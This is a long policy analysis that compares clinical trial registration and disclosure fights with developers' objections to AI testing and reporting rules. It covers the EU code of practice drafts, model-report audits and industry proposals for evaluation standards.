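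WHO staff wrote that the arguments for delay were "neither convincing nor compelling". Davina Ghersi, a researcher on the advisory group, told Humphreys that no objector had produced a concrete example in which full disclosure had harmed a trial or its sponsor. This weakens the companies' case, but only somewhat, because few of them had tried full disclosure of early trials. A bigger weakness is that some information about exploratory trials was already for sale, so rivals could buy what patients and independent researchers could not see.

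The industry's policy changed considerably over the next few years. The table compares the 2005 and 2009 versions of the *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information*, issued by the industry's main associations in Europe (EFPIA), Japan (JPMA) and the United States (PhRMA) and their international federation (IFPMA).

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to register | All except exploratory trials | All trials in patients |
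| Facts to publish | A short list to help patients enrol, without the drug's name, the sample size or the outcomes | All 20 WHO items, as an aim |
| The five disputed items | Possibly a closed archive, for journals | Publication, with delay in exceptional cases |

The 2009 exception let a company delay an item until some country first approved the drug, but the statement set no deadline for drugs that were never approved anywhere. This gap mattered because trials of failed drugs are among those most likely to go unreported.

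A US law passed in September 2007 made registration compulsory for most drug trials after the earliest phase and set penalties for companies that did not comply.

### Europe opens the files

A registry entry is short, while the report on a finished trial can run to thousands of pages. Companies send these reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) when they apply to sell a drug in the EU. In 2013, the agency proposed to publish them.

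EFPIA's *Submission of comments on 'Policy 0070'* (2013) set out the European industry association's objections. The association feared that people could identify patients from supposedly anonymous data, that careless reanalysis could cause health scares, and that publication would reveal commercial secrets. It had some evidence that rivals wanted the documents, since drug companies had made most of the existing requests for access to the agency's files.

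The agency went ahead, but with changes and safeguards that partly addressed each complaint. Under the current policy (European Medicines Agency, 2019), it publishes the reports only after the decision on the drug, or after the company withdraws its application. The files include the trial's protocol, amendments and statistical methods. Readers must agree not to use the files to get their own drugs approved, and the files carry a watermark as a reminder.

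The policy generally treats clinical data as not commercially confidential. A company that wants to redact a passage has to justify the redaction, and if the agency disagrees, it consults the company before publishing. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that the agency has rejected most of the proposed redactions. In the same article, an official at the drug company Janssen advises that the safest course is to leave confidential information out of the reports in the first place. Strict limits on redaction can therefore make reports less informative, unless another rule specifies what they must contain.

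The privacy objection has had a more lasting effect. The agency put off publishing data on individual patients, and Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* suggests that it is unlikely to start publishing them soon.

Two companies, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health, went to court over a separate EU law that lets anyone request documents from the European Medicines Agency. In 2015 the agency had agreed to release reports on one human and one veterinary medicine with some passages removed. The companies argued that it should have presumed the whole reports to be confidential, but they lost their final appeals in January 2020. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the agency may examine each document individually and does not have to presume it is confidential.

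The court also said that, to keep a passage secret, a company must identify it and show, before the agency decides, how publication would specifically and foreseeably harm its business. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data is not enough. PTC had not given the agency a specific explanation of the harm, and the court held that witness statements submitted after the decision came too late.

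### Whether research or competition suffered

Drug companies increased their research after registration began, when they would probably have cut it if registration had badly damaged the incentive to develop drugs. The US Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2021 that the industry spent $83 billion on research and development in 2019, about ten times its annual spending in the 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. American regulators approved 60% more new drugs in the 2010s than in the decade before.

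These figures rule out a collapse, but not a smaller loss. Spending might have grown faster without registration, and some small companies may have dropped projects that nobody else heard about. The requests for EMA files don't settle the matter either. A company that reads about a rival's failed trial can avoid repeating it, which saves money and spares patients. The agency gives this kind of learning as one reason for its policy, but the rival may still feel that it paid for research that helped a competitor.

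### What registration revealed and did not fix

Once plans were public, outsiders could compare them with the published results. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues did this in 2009 for 323 trials in three fields of medicine. Only 147 had been registered before the trial ended, with the main outcome clearly stated. In 46 of those (31%), the main outcome in the article differed from the registered one. Mathieu's team could work out the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

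The problem persisted ten years later, when Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals that had all endorsed good reporting standards. They found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. They wrote to the journals about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Results also often arrive late or not at all. American law requires many trials to report within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 64% had reported and only 41% had done so on time. The government had not fined anyone. Drug companies, which had objected most loudly, were considerably more likely to comply than universities and hospitals.

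Registration may still have changed what researchers claim. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart and lung trials with American public funding. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare a main outcome publicly, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard care that new treatments were compared with, so registration probably does not explain the whole drop.

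The audits suggest that a registered plan works only if somebody compares it with the report and can act on a mismatch. Journal editors could do both for each article but often did not. Without the registries, though, Mathieu and Goldacre could not have counted the mismatches.

### How a trial can change its plan

Drug researchers also face surprises, and a registered protocol does not stop them from responding. If patients join too slowly or a side effect appears, they amend the protocol, and a safety problem can justify immediate action. The American registry keeps dated copies of earlier versions of each entry, so a reader can see whether researchers added a new main outcome before or after the trial ended. This record of changes is the model for dated amendments in AI testing.

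Researchers who expect to make changes can use an adaptive design, which states in advance what may change and what result would trigger it. Suppose researchers plan to enrol 1,000 patients and check the results after every 200, so they can stop early if the drug works. If they use the usual 5% significance standard at each of the five checks, a useless drug will pass at least one of them about 14% of the time. Because they chose the number of checks beforehand, they can correct for this by setting a stricter standard, for example about 1.6% at each check, which brings the overall chance of a false success back to 5%.

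An adaptive trial can move quickly. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, began in March 2020 with several drugs. By June, the researchers had stopped testing hydroxychloroquine, which did not help, and had found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. They later added other treatments through new numbered versions of the same protocol.

An adaptive design covers only the changes that researchers planned in advance, and they need an ordinary amendment for any others. AI testers could likewise combine preset triggers with dated amendments.

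### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug company eventually has to reveal its molecule, but a patent stops others from selling it. AI developers protect many of their training methods by secrecy alone, so a method loses its protection if it leaks. Their objection to disclosing how they built a model is therefore stronger than the drug companies' objection was. But a test report seldom needs those details, and a developer that does not intend to patent its test methods cannot lose a patent by describing them.

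The timing of disclosure is also less of a problem in AI than in drug development. Rivals can learn from a registry entry what a drug company is working on many years before the drug goes on sale. A model report normally comes out at release, when competitors can already try the model. A test plan filed before release could reveal more, but the developer could keep it confidential for the few weeks until launch.

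AI developers replace their models within months and change the safeguards and tools around them even sooner, so they have to do the paperwork more often and each report loses its value faster. A drug company may spend years on a trial, so the hours that go into a registry entry hardly matter. Patients also buy the same molecule that the researchers tested, so a trial from 2010 can still inform a prescription today. Medicine offers little guidance on how much testing to repeat after a small update.

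The history of trial registration is even less helpful for judging whether fixed protocols and standard reports would aid attackers. Nobody seriously argued that publishing a trial's sample size or main outcome would help a terrorist, and the European policy has no procedure for dangerous knowledge comparable to an attestation.

The largest difference is that regulators in the EU and the US can refuse to approve a drug, while no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. The EMA has trial reports to publish because companies must submit them to sell a medicine through the EU's central procedure, and the 2020 rulings concerned papers already in its files. An AI company also does not need a medical journal to reach its customers. Even with regulators and journals able to put this pressure on drug companies, more than a third of the trials in DeVito's study had not reported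 their results.

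## How developers' objections changed the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a closer comparison than medicine. Developers objected to specific testing and reporting rules while experts were writing the code, and the published drafts show what happened to each rule.

### The code and its drafts

The code is a voluntary guide to complying with a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups took part. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The second followed on 19 December, the third on 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks after its deadline. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", those capable enough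 to cause serious harm across the EU.

Microsoft's German subsidiary filed two papers about the code in the Bundestag's lobby register, where companies must disclose such papers. The register entry, the German Bundestag's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), shows that Microsoft sent both to the German economics ministry in 2025. It sent the two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* on 10 February and the five-page *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April. Microsoft sent each paper after the drafters' deadline for comments had passed, so these were appeals to a government rather than its formal comments on the code.

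### What became of Microsoft's demands

The table shows six demands as they appear in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final text. The "framework" is the developer's general safety policy, and "notification" is when the developer tells the Commission that a model falls under the strictest rules.

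| Microsoft's demand | Second draft | Third draft | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the fixed share of engineering hours | Suggested target of 75% of the hours spent on the largest non-safety project | No target | No target | Met |
| End six-monthly assessments of the framework | Every six months | Every 12 months, or after "material changes" | Every 12 months or sooner, plus six-monthly report updates for the most capable models | Partly met |
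| Drop the model assessment due four weeks after notification | Assessment of the framework within four weeks | Forecasts, risks and test plans for the model within four weeks | Only the framework due within four weeks | Mostly met |
| Drop set qualifications for test teams | "Necessary qualifications" | Several members with specified kinds of experience | Academic or professional expertise | Partly met |
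| Make external assessment optional | Required for some risks | Required for all identified risks, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions | Refused |
| Narrow the documentation | Long list, including how the model's design "departs from standard" practice | Standard form, still with the item on unusual designs | Standard form, which regulators see on request | Partly met |

### A target for engineering hours

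The second draft suggested a way to check that developers were trying hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. For the most serious risks, developers would spend at least 75% as many engineering hours on this elicitation as on their largest project unrelated to safety. Large developers would also devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety work. The drafters labelled both figures "potential" indicators, so the figures were less rigid than Microsoft's complaint implied.

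Microsoft objected, with good reason, that a quota of hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. If a company's largest project took 1,000 hours, its quota for a biology test would be 750. If new software then let staff run an equally good test in 200 hours, the company would miss the quota, while a rival could meet it by working slowly.

The drafters removed the 75% target because it did not suit the size and structure of many developers and "would not be sufficient either". They dropped the 10% target because companies could game it, presumably by relabelling ordinary research as safety research.

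But the 75% target addressed a real problem: developers have little incentive to get a high score on a bioweapons test. The third draft replaced the target with an instruction to bring out the upper limit of a model's abilities and explain in the model report how they had tried to do so. That is a better goal, though harder for an outsider to check. The drafters could also have asked developers to report the hours without setting a target, much as the Frontier Model Forum has suggested.

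### The four-week deadline

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk. It may learn this before training begins, since it has to plan how much computing to buy. The third draft of the code would then have given the developer four weeks to send an assessment of that particular model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

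Suppose a company learns on 1 January that its next model will pass the threshold, and notifies the Commission on 15 January. The assessment is due on 12 February. If training ends on 31 March and the main tests take another four weeks, the company must file its assessment almost seven weeks before the model is finished and about eleven weeks before it has the results.

Microsoft said that such an assessment would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". Microsoft was right that a forecast made during training is less informative about a model than tests of the finished version. However, the drafters had asked only for results that were already available and for an overview of the developer's planned risk analysis, as far as it was known.

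The assessment's test plan was not premature, because a plan is most useful before the results exist. It was also the closest these drafts came to a fixed protocol for an individual model. Microsoft proposed deleting the measure and moving "appropriate portions" of it into the framework and the model report. The drafters could have solved the timing problem by keeping the test plan as a separate document due just before the main tests began.

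The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a developer to confirm its framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release. The framework must state in advance how the developer will decide whether a risk is acceptable and at what points it will run quick extra tests. It does not have to specify which questions to use in a particular test or how many times to run it.

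Developers may change the framework, but must keep a changelog with the date, a version number, and an explanation of what changed and why. Like California's rule, this in effect requires dated amendments only for the general policy.

### How often to reassess

The second draft required developers to check every six months whether their framework was still adequate. Six months after each release, they also had to check whether they had followed it. Microsoft objected that reporting on these checks would take safety engineers and researchers away from their work to produce "redundant documentation". It wanted updates only after a major shift in a model's risks.

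Repeating an assessment when nothing has changed is wasteful. But Microsoft's proposal would let the developer decide whether a change was major enough to require an update, and the developer might prefer to overlook a major change. A fixed date limits how long it can delay an update. Neither paper estimates how many hours the six-monthly reports would have taken, so it is unclear how much safety work they would have displaced.

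The final text combines the two approaches by requiring the developer to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has good reason to think that the framework is becoming less adequate or that it is following the framework less closely. Such reasons include a serious incident or near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable.

The final text is stricter about past compliance than the third draft. The third draft required a yearly assessment of whether the developer was likely to follow its framework over the next year, and left past compliance to updates of the model reports. The final version requires the yearly assessment to list any times the developer broke its own rules, with the reasons.

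The six-month interval also returned for model reports, which developers must update at least that often for their most capable models unless an exception applies. One exception, which OpenAI mentions in its framework, is the coming release of a better model. Microsoft therefore got fewer reviews of the general policy, but regular reporting remained.

### Who may run the tests

The third draft introduced detailed qualifications for test teams. Several members of each team had to have relevant research or engineering experience, have designed a respected test, or have worked in the field for at least three years. Microsoft objected to requirements such as a doctorate, saying that they reflected one type of assessor and that there was no evidence such people did better work.

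The rule gave a doctorate as only one example of how to show research experience, so a team could have qualified without one. Microsoft had a better point about large companies, where researchers may design a test and security engineers run it, but the rule did not require every team member to be qualified. The final text accepts academic or professional expertise. A reporting rule could be looser still, because readers can judge whether the testers were suitable if the developer states who they were.

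The argument over outside assessors was more serious. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reports that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". Developers told the drafters that there were too few capable assessors, and that compulsory assessments could be unnecessary and onerous and might turn into a system of official approval. Other groups wanted stricter rules. The think tank interface (2025) called outside assessment vital to the integrity of safety processes and described the question as "fiercely contested".

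In the second draft, the drafters applied the requirement to a risk only if the developer lacked the expertise to assess it or could not show that its model was no more dangerous in that respect than models already on sale. They also pointed out that developers could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and release the model anyway.

The third draft extended the requirement to every identified risk but exempted models that were as safe as an existing one. It delayed the requirement until November 2025 to give developers time to find assessors, and it let developers reject any assessor who would not protect trade secrets.

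Microsoft still wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only if a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and a qualified assessor was available. A company with good testers of its own would therefore never be encouraged to bring in an outsider, however dangerous its model. This treats outside assessors as a substitute for missing skills and ignores their independence, which is valuable even when the company's own staff are excellent.

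Microsoft's legal argument is stronger. The AI Act mentions both internal and external testing but does not require external testing for every model. The drafters could reply that signing the code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as the default way to demonstrate compliance, so a company may feel some pressure to accept duties that go beyond the law.

The final text keeps the requirement, with two exemptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt if its model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is a fair response to the shortage of evaluators, provided the developer starts looking early enough.

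Microsoft also failed to remove the emphasis on deep access. Under the code, outside evaluators should get whatever access they need, which can include a model's internal workings and a version with few safeguards. Microsoft had more success on the rules for testing after release. It objected to the second draft's call for "non-restrictive" access, and under the third draft, access through a developer's usual programming interface would be enough, as long as it covered some versions without the usual safeguards.

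### The documentation said to expose secrets

Microsoft warned in its February paper that the documentation rules threatened trade secrets and could create information hazards. The paper gave no example of an information hazard, but it gave two of possible trade secrets: a description of how a model's design departed from standard practice and an account of each stage of training.

The two examples are plausible trade secrets. But under the second draft, only the AI Office and national authorities could have asked for these descriptions, and the AI Act requires them to protect confidential information. Officials can leak or lose documents, but that risk was much smaller than the risk from publishing them.

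By April, Microsoft welcomed the transparency section's closer alignment with the act, but it still wanted to replace the item on unusual designs with a description of how design choices affected the model's behaviour. This was sensible, because regulators mostly need to know what a model can do. Microsoft also asked to report the amount of training data as a range instead of a figure rounded to two digits. A range would probably show roughly how large the dataset was, and a rival would learn less from it if it leaked.

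It also wanted to remove two items: the methods used to create synthetic training data and the computing needed to run the model. It objected to the second on grounds of legal scope rather than secrecy, arguing that the AI Act covers only what a developer uses to build a model.

Some developers worried that the code would require too little disclosure. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) said the third draft's weaker transparency requirements were a concern for smaller companies and other groups. Hugging Face hosts models that other companies build on, so its interests differ from those of a company that keeps its best models private.

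These documentation rules mostly cover how a developer built its model. Neither paper describes the number of test questions, the number of runs or the uncertainty of a score as a trade secret.

### Who signed

Microsoft signed the final code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Microsoft's signature suggests that it found the remaining rules tolerable, including the one on external assessment. Its objections may still have been sincere, since the drafters had met some of them and a company can accept a rule it dislikes.

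Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July 2025 that the final version was better than the original proposals, but he still feared that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and "requirements that expose trade secrets" could hold back AI in Europe. The concern about approvals is hard to connect to the safety chapter, because developers do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model.

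Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The rule on external assessment gives some support to his claim about scope. But Meta is still subject to the act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on dangerous abilities, outside evaluators and model reports. It rejected the parts on copyright and general documentation, calling them harmful to innovation and saying that the copyright rules went too far.

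The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained about the third draft's external assessments and the threat to trade secrets. In July it said the final code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". It repeated the companies' objections without adding figures, so its statements are weak independent evidence of the cost.

More than 40 European companies also signed an open letter that month asking the Commission to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral's chief executive was among the signatories, but Mistral soon agreed to sign the code, so it was evidently willing to follow the testing rules even while seeking a delay to the law.

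### Did lobbying change the text?

The drafters made several of the changes Microsoft wanted, but this does not prove that Microsoft caused them. The drafters had warned in December that the text would probably change a lot, and they received 336 submissions on the second draft. Other people may have made the same points, or the drafters may have found the problems themselves.

The dates do not settle the question either. When Microsoft wrote to the ministry on 10 February, the third draft was due the following week, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft came out a month later, so the ministry had time to pass on the complaints, but the register does not record whether it did. Microsoft may also have complained directly to the drafters earlier.

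The drafters' own notes are better evidence. In the third draft, they wrote that they had simplified the process for regular assessments because many participants, "in particular providers", thought it would create too much paperwork. Developers as a group therefore clearly influenced that change. The evidence that they influenced the engineering hours is weaker, because the drafters gave their own reasons and did not mention developers' complaints.

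Some changes between the second and third drafts went against Microsoft. The qualifications for test teams became more detailed, and the rule on external assessment covered more risks. Microsoft also asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, arguing that this risk depends heavily on the product built around a model, but it stayed on the list, according to ALLAI's summary. Google has since included a section on manipulation in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, so developers can at least attempt such an assessment.

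Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), using lobbying papers and interviews with participants. They found that developers could discuss the drafts with the chairs in special workshops, while civil society groups mostly attended large online meetings where they had few chances to speak and could vote for questions with emojis. They concluded that big technology companies had a structural advantage and used it to weaken the code.

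The finding on access is well supported, because the drafters themselves list the developers' workshops among the main features of the process. The workshops had a practical reason, since developers had to apply the rules and knew the most about how their tests worked. According to the Commission's page for the third draft, the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other developers' models. These could have reduced the imbalance in access, but only late in the process.

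The conclusion about influence is less certain. People who felt excluded may have been more willing to give interviews, and both groups already opposed corporate lobbying. The investigation appeared in April 2025, more than two months before the final text, so it could not account for the demands the drafters eventually refused. To measure the workshops' effect, a researcher would need records of what each company asked for there and how the drafters responded.

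Some legislators thought the drafters had conceded too much to developers. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to object that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. They said it was "dangerous, undemocratic" for a code to narrow what legislators had agreed in a law. In July, members of the parliament also criticised the late removal of public transparency measures from the safety chapter.

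Like Meta, the legislators objected that the code departed from the act, but they wanted the opposite result. Meta thought the code added duties, while the legislators thought it removed some. Both could be right, since the code could add duties in some rules and remove them in others.

### What the code requires in late 2026

A developer that has signed the safety chapter must run a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and it can run quicker tests between full assessments at points it has chosen in advance. This is close to the mix of full assessments and quick tests that would suit frequent releases.

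The developer must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report and complete the full version within 15 business days. This partly answers the objection that release-day deadlines lead to rushed reports, though it would not help a company that needed several months.

Developers must give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming or changing them. The public gets only summaries of the frameworks and model reports, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries. The code therefore addresses most complaints about confidentiality by sending the details to a regulator. Unlike STREAM, it does not list facts about each test that the public must receive.

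The AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait a year before enforcing them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could, from 2 August 2026, demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

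The Commission enforces the act, not the code. Georgetown University's CSET says that regulators will presume that a developer following the code complies with the act, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory could therefore follow every measure and still have to answer the Commission's questions. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, can comply with the act if it persuades the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

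The code can also change, and the chairs suggested reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. Two years is a long time for rules about testing, but the final text requires up-to-date methods rather than specific tests.

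## What developers disclose and propose when the choice is theirs

Under the EU code, developers give a regulator most details of their tests and decide for themselves how much more to tell the public. What they choose to disclose, and the regulations they propose, help show how consistently they apply their own objections.

### Three model reports against one checklist

In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, three of the researchers who wrote STREAM, used it to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers these three reports because they were among the most detailed available, so it describes the industry's better reporting. Some other companies had published too little to compare, or no report at all on their best model.

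The researchers rated every chemical and biological benchmark in each report. They counted a criterion as partly satisfied if the report included everything at STREAM's minimum level, and as satisfied if it also included most of the fuller level. Usually two of them rated a benchmark separately, though only one made the first ratings for Gemini. All three then discussed the ratings and voted on the few remaining disagreements. They also sent the ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

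Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. Results for individual tests were lower.

| Model | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, with open-ended questions | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
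| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its scores, but it left out the human experts' scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

The same test shows how much a missing explanation can matter. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the single-answer format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not explain how the format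 might affect the result, although it clearly explained its changes to ProtocolQA in the same document.

### When a rival publishes the missing fact

A fact that helps attackers is dangerous no matter which company publishes it. So if OpenAI publishes a kind of detail that Google leaves out, either OpenAI was reckless or Google probably left it out for some reason other than danger.

Some invented numbers illustrate how strong this evidence might be. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company omitted a fact because it was dangerous or for some other reason, such as haste. Suppose also that each of the company's two rivals would publish a dangerous fact 10% of the time and a harmless one 50% of the time. At least one rival would then publish a dangerous fact 19% of the time and a harmless one 75% of the time. If at least one does, the probability that danger explains the omission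 falls from 50% to 20% (19 ÷ (19 + 75)). If neither does, it rises to 76%.

The second figure assumes that the rivals decide independently and are fairly willing to publish harmless facts. If all three companies withhold a fact because it would lead to awkward questions, their shared silence is weak evidence of danger.

The clearest case is Google's omission of the experts' scores on the virology test. Those scores describe people rather than Google's model, and two rivals had already published them, so leaving them out could not have protected the public or a trade secret. Google could have explained in one sentence that the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

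The inference is weaker for details that differ between companies. A developer with an unusually good elicitation method has more to lose by describing it than a rival that uses ordinary prompts. Some tests also come from outside suppliers, which may restrict what their customers can publish. The consulting firm Deloitte supplied Anthropic's private questions on biological weapons, whereas ProtocolQA began as a public benchmark. The gap between OpenAI's two tests in the table could have a similar cause.

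Reed and colleagues suggest that secrecy and danger may explain some omissions, but they do not report that the companies gave those reasons. STREAM also did not exist when the companies published these reports. The comparison therefore weakens secrecy and danger as possible excuses, but it does not show that any company used them in bad faith.

No report clearly stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, which was one of seven criteria that none of the reports met. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, while OpenAI set thresholds in advance but kept them internal. Neither explained how results from several tests would combine into a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that developers publish in advance a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher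 risk, and remain free to revise their interpretation later. Neither confidentiality nor the pace of research seems likely to prevent that.

These are only three reports from one spring, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. But longer reports do not solve the problem that developers choose what to disclose. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights a passage about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, where Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

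### What Anthropic has asked governments to require

Anthropic has published enough policy proposals to show which of its views have changed. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, a reply to a US government consultation in June 2023, Anthropic proposed that companies be legally required to disclose their evaluation methods and results, though not publicly if this would expose confidential information. Companies would also have to let outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour before a release. Before starting a large training run, they would have to register it confidentially with their government and include a safety plan and a risk assessment.

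Anthropic evidently thought that a developer could write a safety plan and file it before training, without knowing exactly what the model would be able to do. Such a plan is not a detailed test protocol. Filing it confidentially also dealt with the fear that rivals would read it.

Anthropic wanted government agencies to eventually set evaluation standards that companies would have to meet. But it warned policymakers against "static standards", because finding out what a model can do was still a joint research problem for auditors and developers. Its July 2025 warning about rigid standards repeated this earlier concern, which makes it more likely to be sincere. The larger change was that its 2025 proposal relied mainly on publication and left out the compulsory outside testing it had supported two years earlier.

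By June 2026, Anthropic was arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough because AI was advancing so quickly. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that large developers publish regular risk reports as well as a report on each model, and that at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's evaluations and risk reports. Under the proposal, the government could block or deter a dangerous release, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue.

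In this proposal, Anthropic concedes a lot on confidentiality, since an outsider would need to see enough to write a useful review. It also accepts that a release may have to wait. To address cost, it would apply the duties only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only for models above a computing threshold. The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that sell almost nothing.

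Anthropic concedes less on fixed protocols in the proposal. In the summary, it asks developers to explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks, but doesn't ask them to settle the details of each test beforehand. Developers would still choose their tests, and the evaluator would review those choices.

### A common test run by the industry

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, went further on standard tests. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed an American standards body with federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. The body would develop test protocols and use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and replace saturated ones. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually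 write its own held-out tests. The industry would provide most of the funding.

Hassabis's proposal would give all frontier developers the same set of tests, which is the demand that most limits a company's freedom. It also addresses several of the usual objections. Quarterly updates would keep the tests current, held-out questions would stay secret, and pooled funding would spread the cost. However, Hassabis asks for little public reporting, as developers would only be "encouraged" to publish reports with technical details.

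Hassabis proposes that companies at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Once the process had proved effective, models would have to pass it before release in the United States. He does not specify who would decide that it was ready to become compulsory. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making it compulsory, as well as independent audits.

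Google's own releases show that even a full 30-day review would not require slower launches, because reviews can overlap. If Google had submitted each Gemini 4 model 30 days before its actual release date, reviewers would have had three of them at once between 19 and 28 October:

- Carbon from 28 September to 28 October
- Hydrogen from 13 October to 12 November
- Neon from 19 October to 18 November

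The reviewers would need enough staff for three models, and Google would have to finish each model a month before launch. If it could not, the first launch would be late, but later launches could still follow at the same intervals.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three planned to set up a body without government oversight by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unclear.

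The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the lack of a government supervisor was partly the result of politics. That lack still matters, because critics think FINRA is too lenient even with the Securities and Exchange Commission supervising it. Kahn cites the consultancy SLCG, which advises securities litigation firms and identified at least 13 brokerages that deserved to be labelled high-risk. FINRA labelled none in its first year with the power to do so.

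The plan also narrows the objection to standard tests. Companies can consistently oppose tests written into law while supporting tests that an industry body updates every quarter, because the body can react faster. But they can no longer argue that common tests are impossible or inherently harmful, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about who writes the tests and who can change them.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

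In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was weaker than the company's June proposal on some of the points that matter most for testing.

| | June proposal | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for independent evaluators | Government and industry would set them | Evaluators could certify themselves |
| Stopping a release | Government power to block or deter | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court |
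| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the proposal | Some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting would no longer apply |

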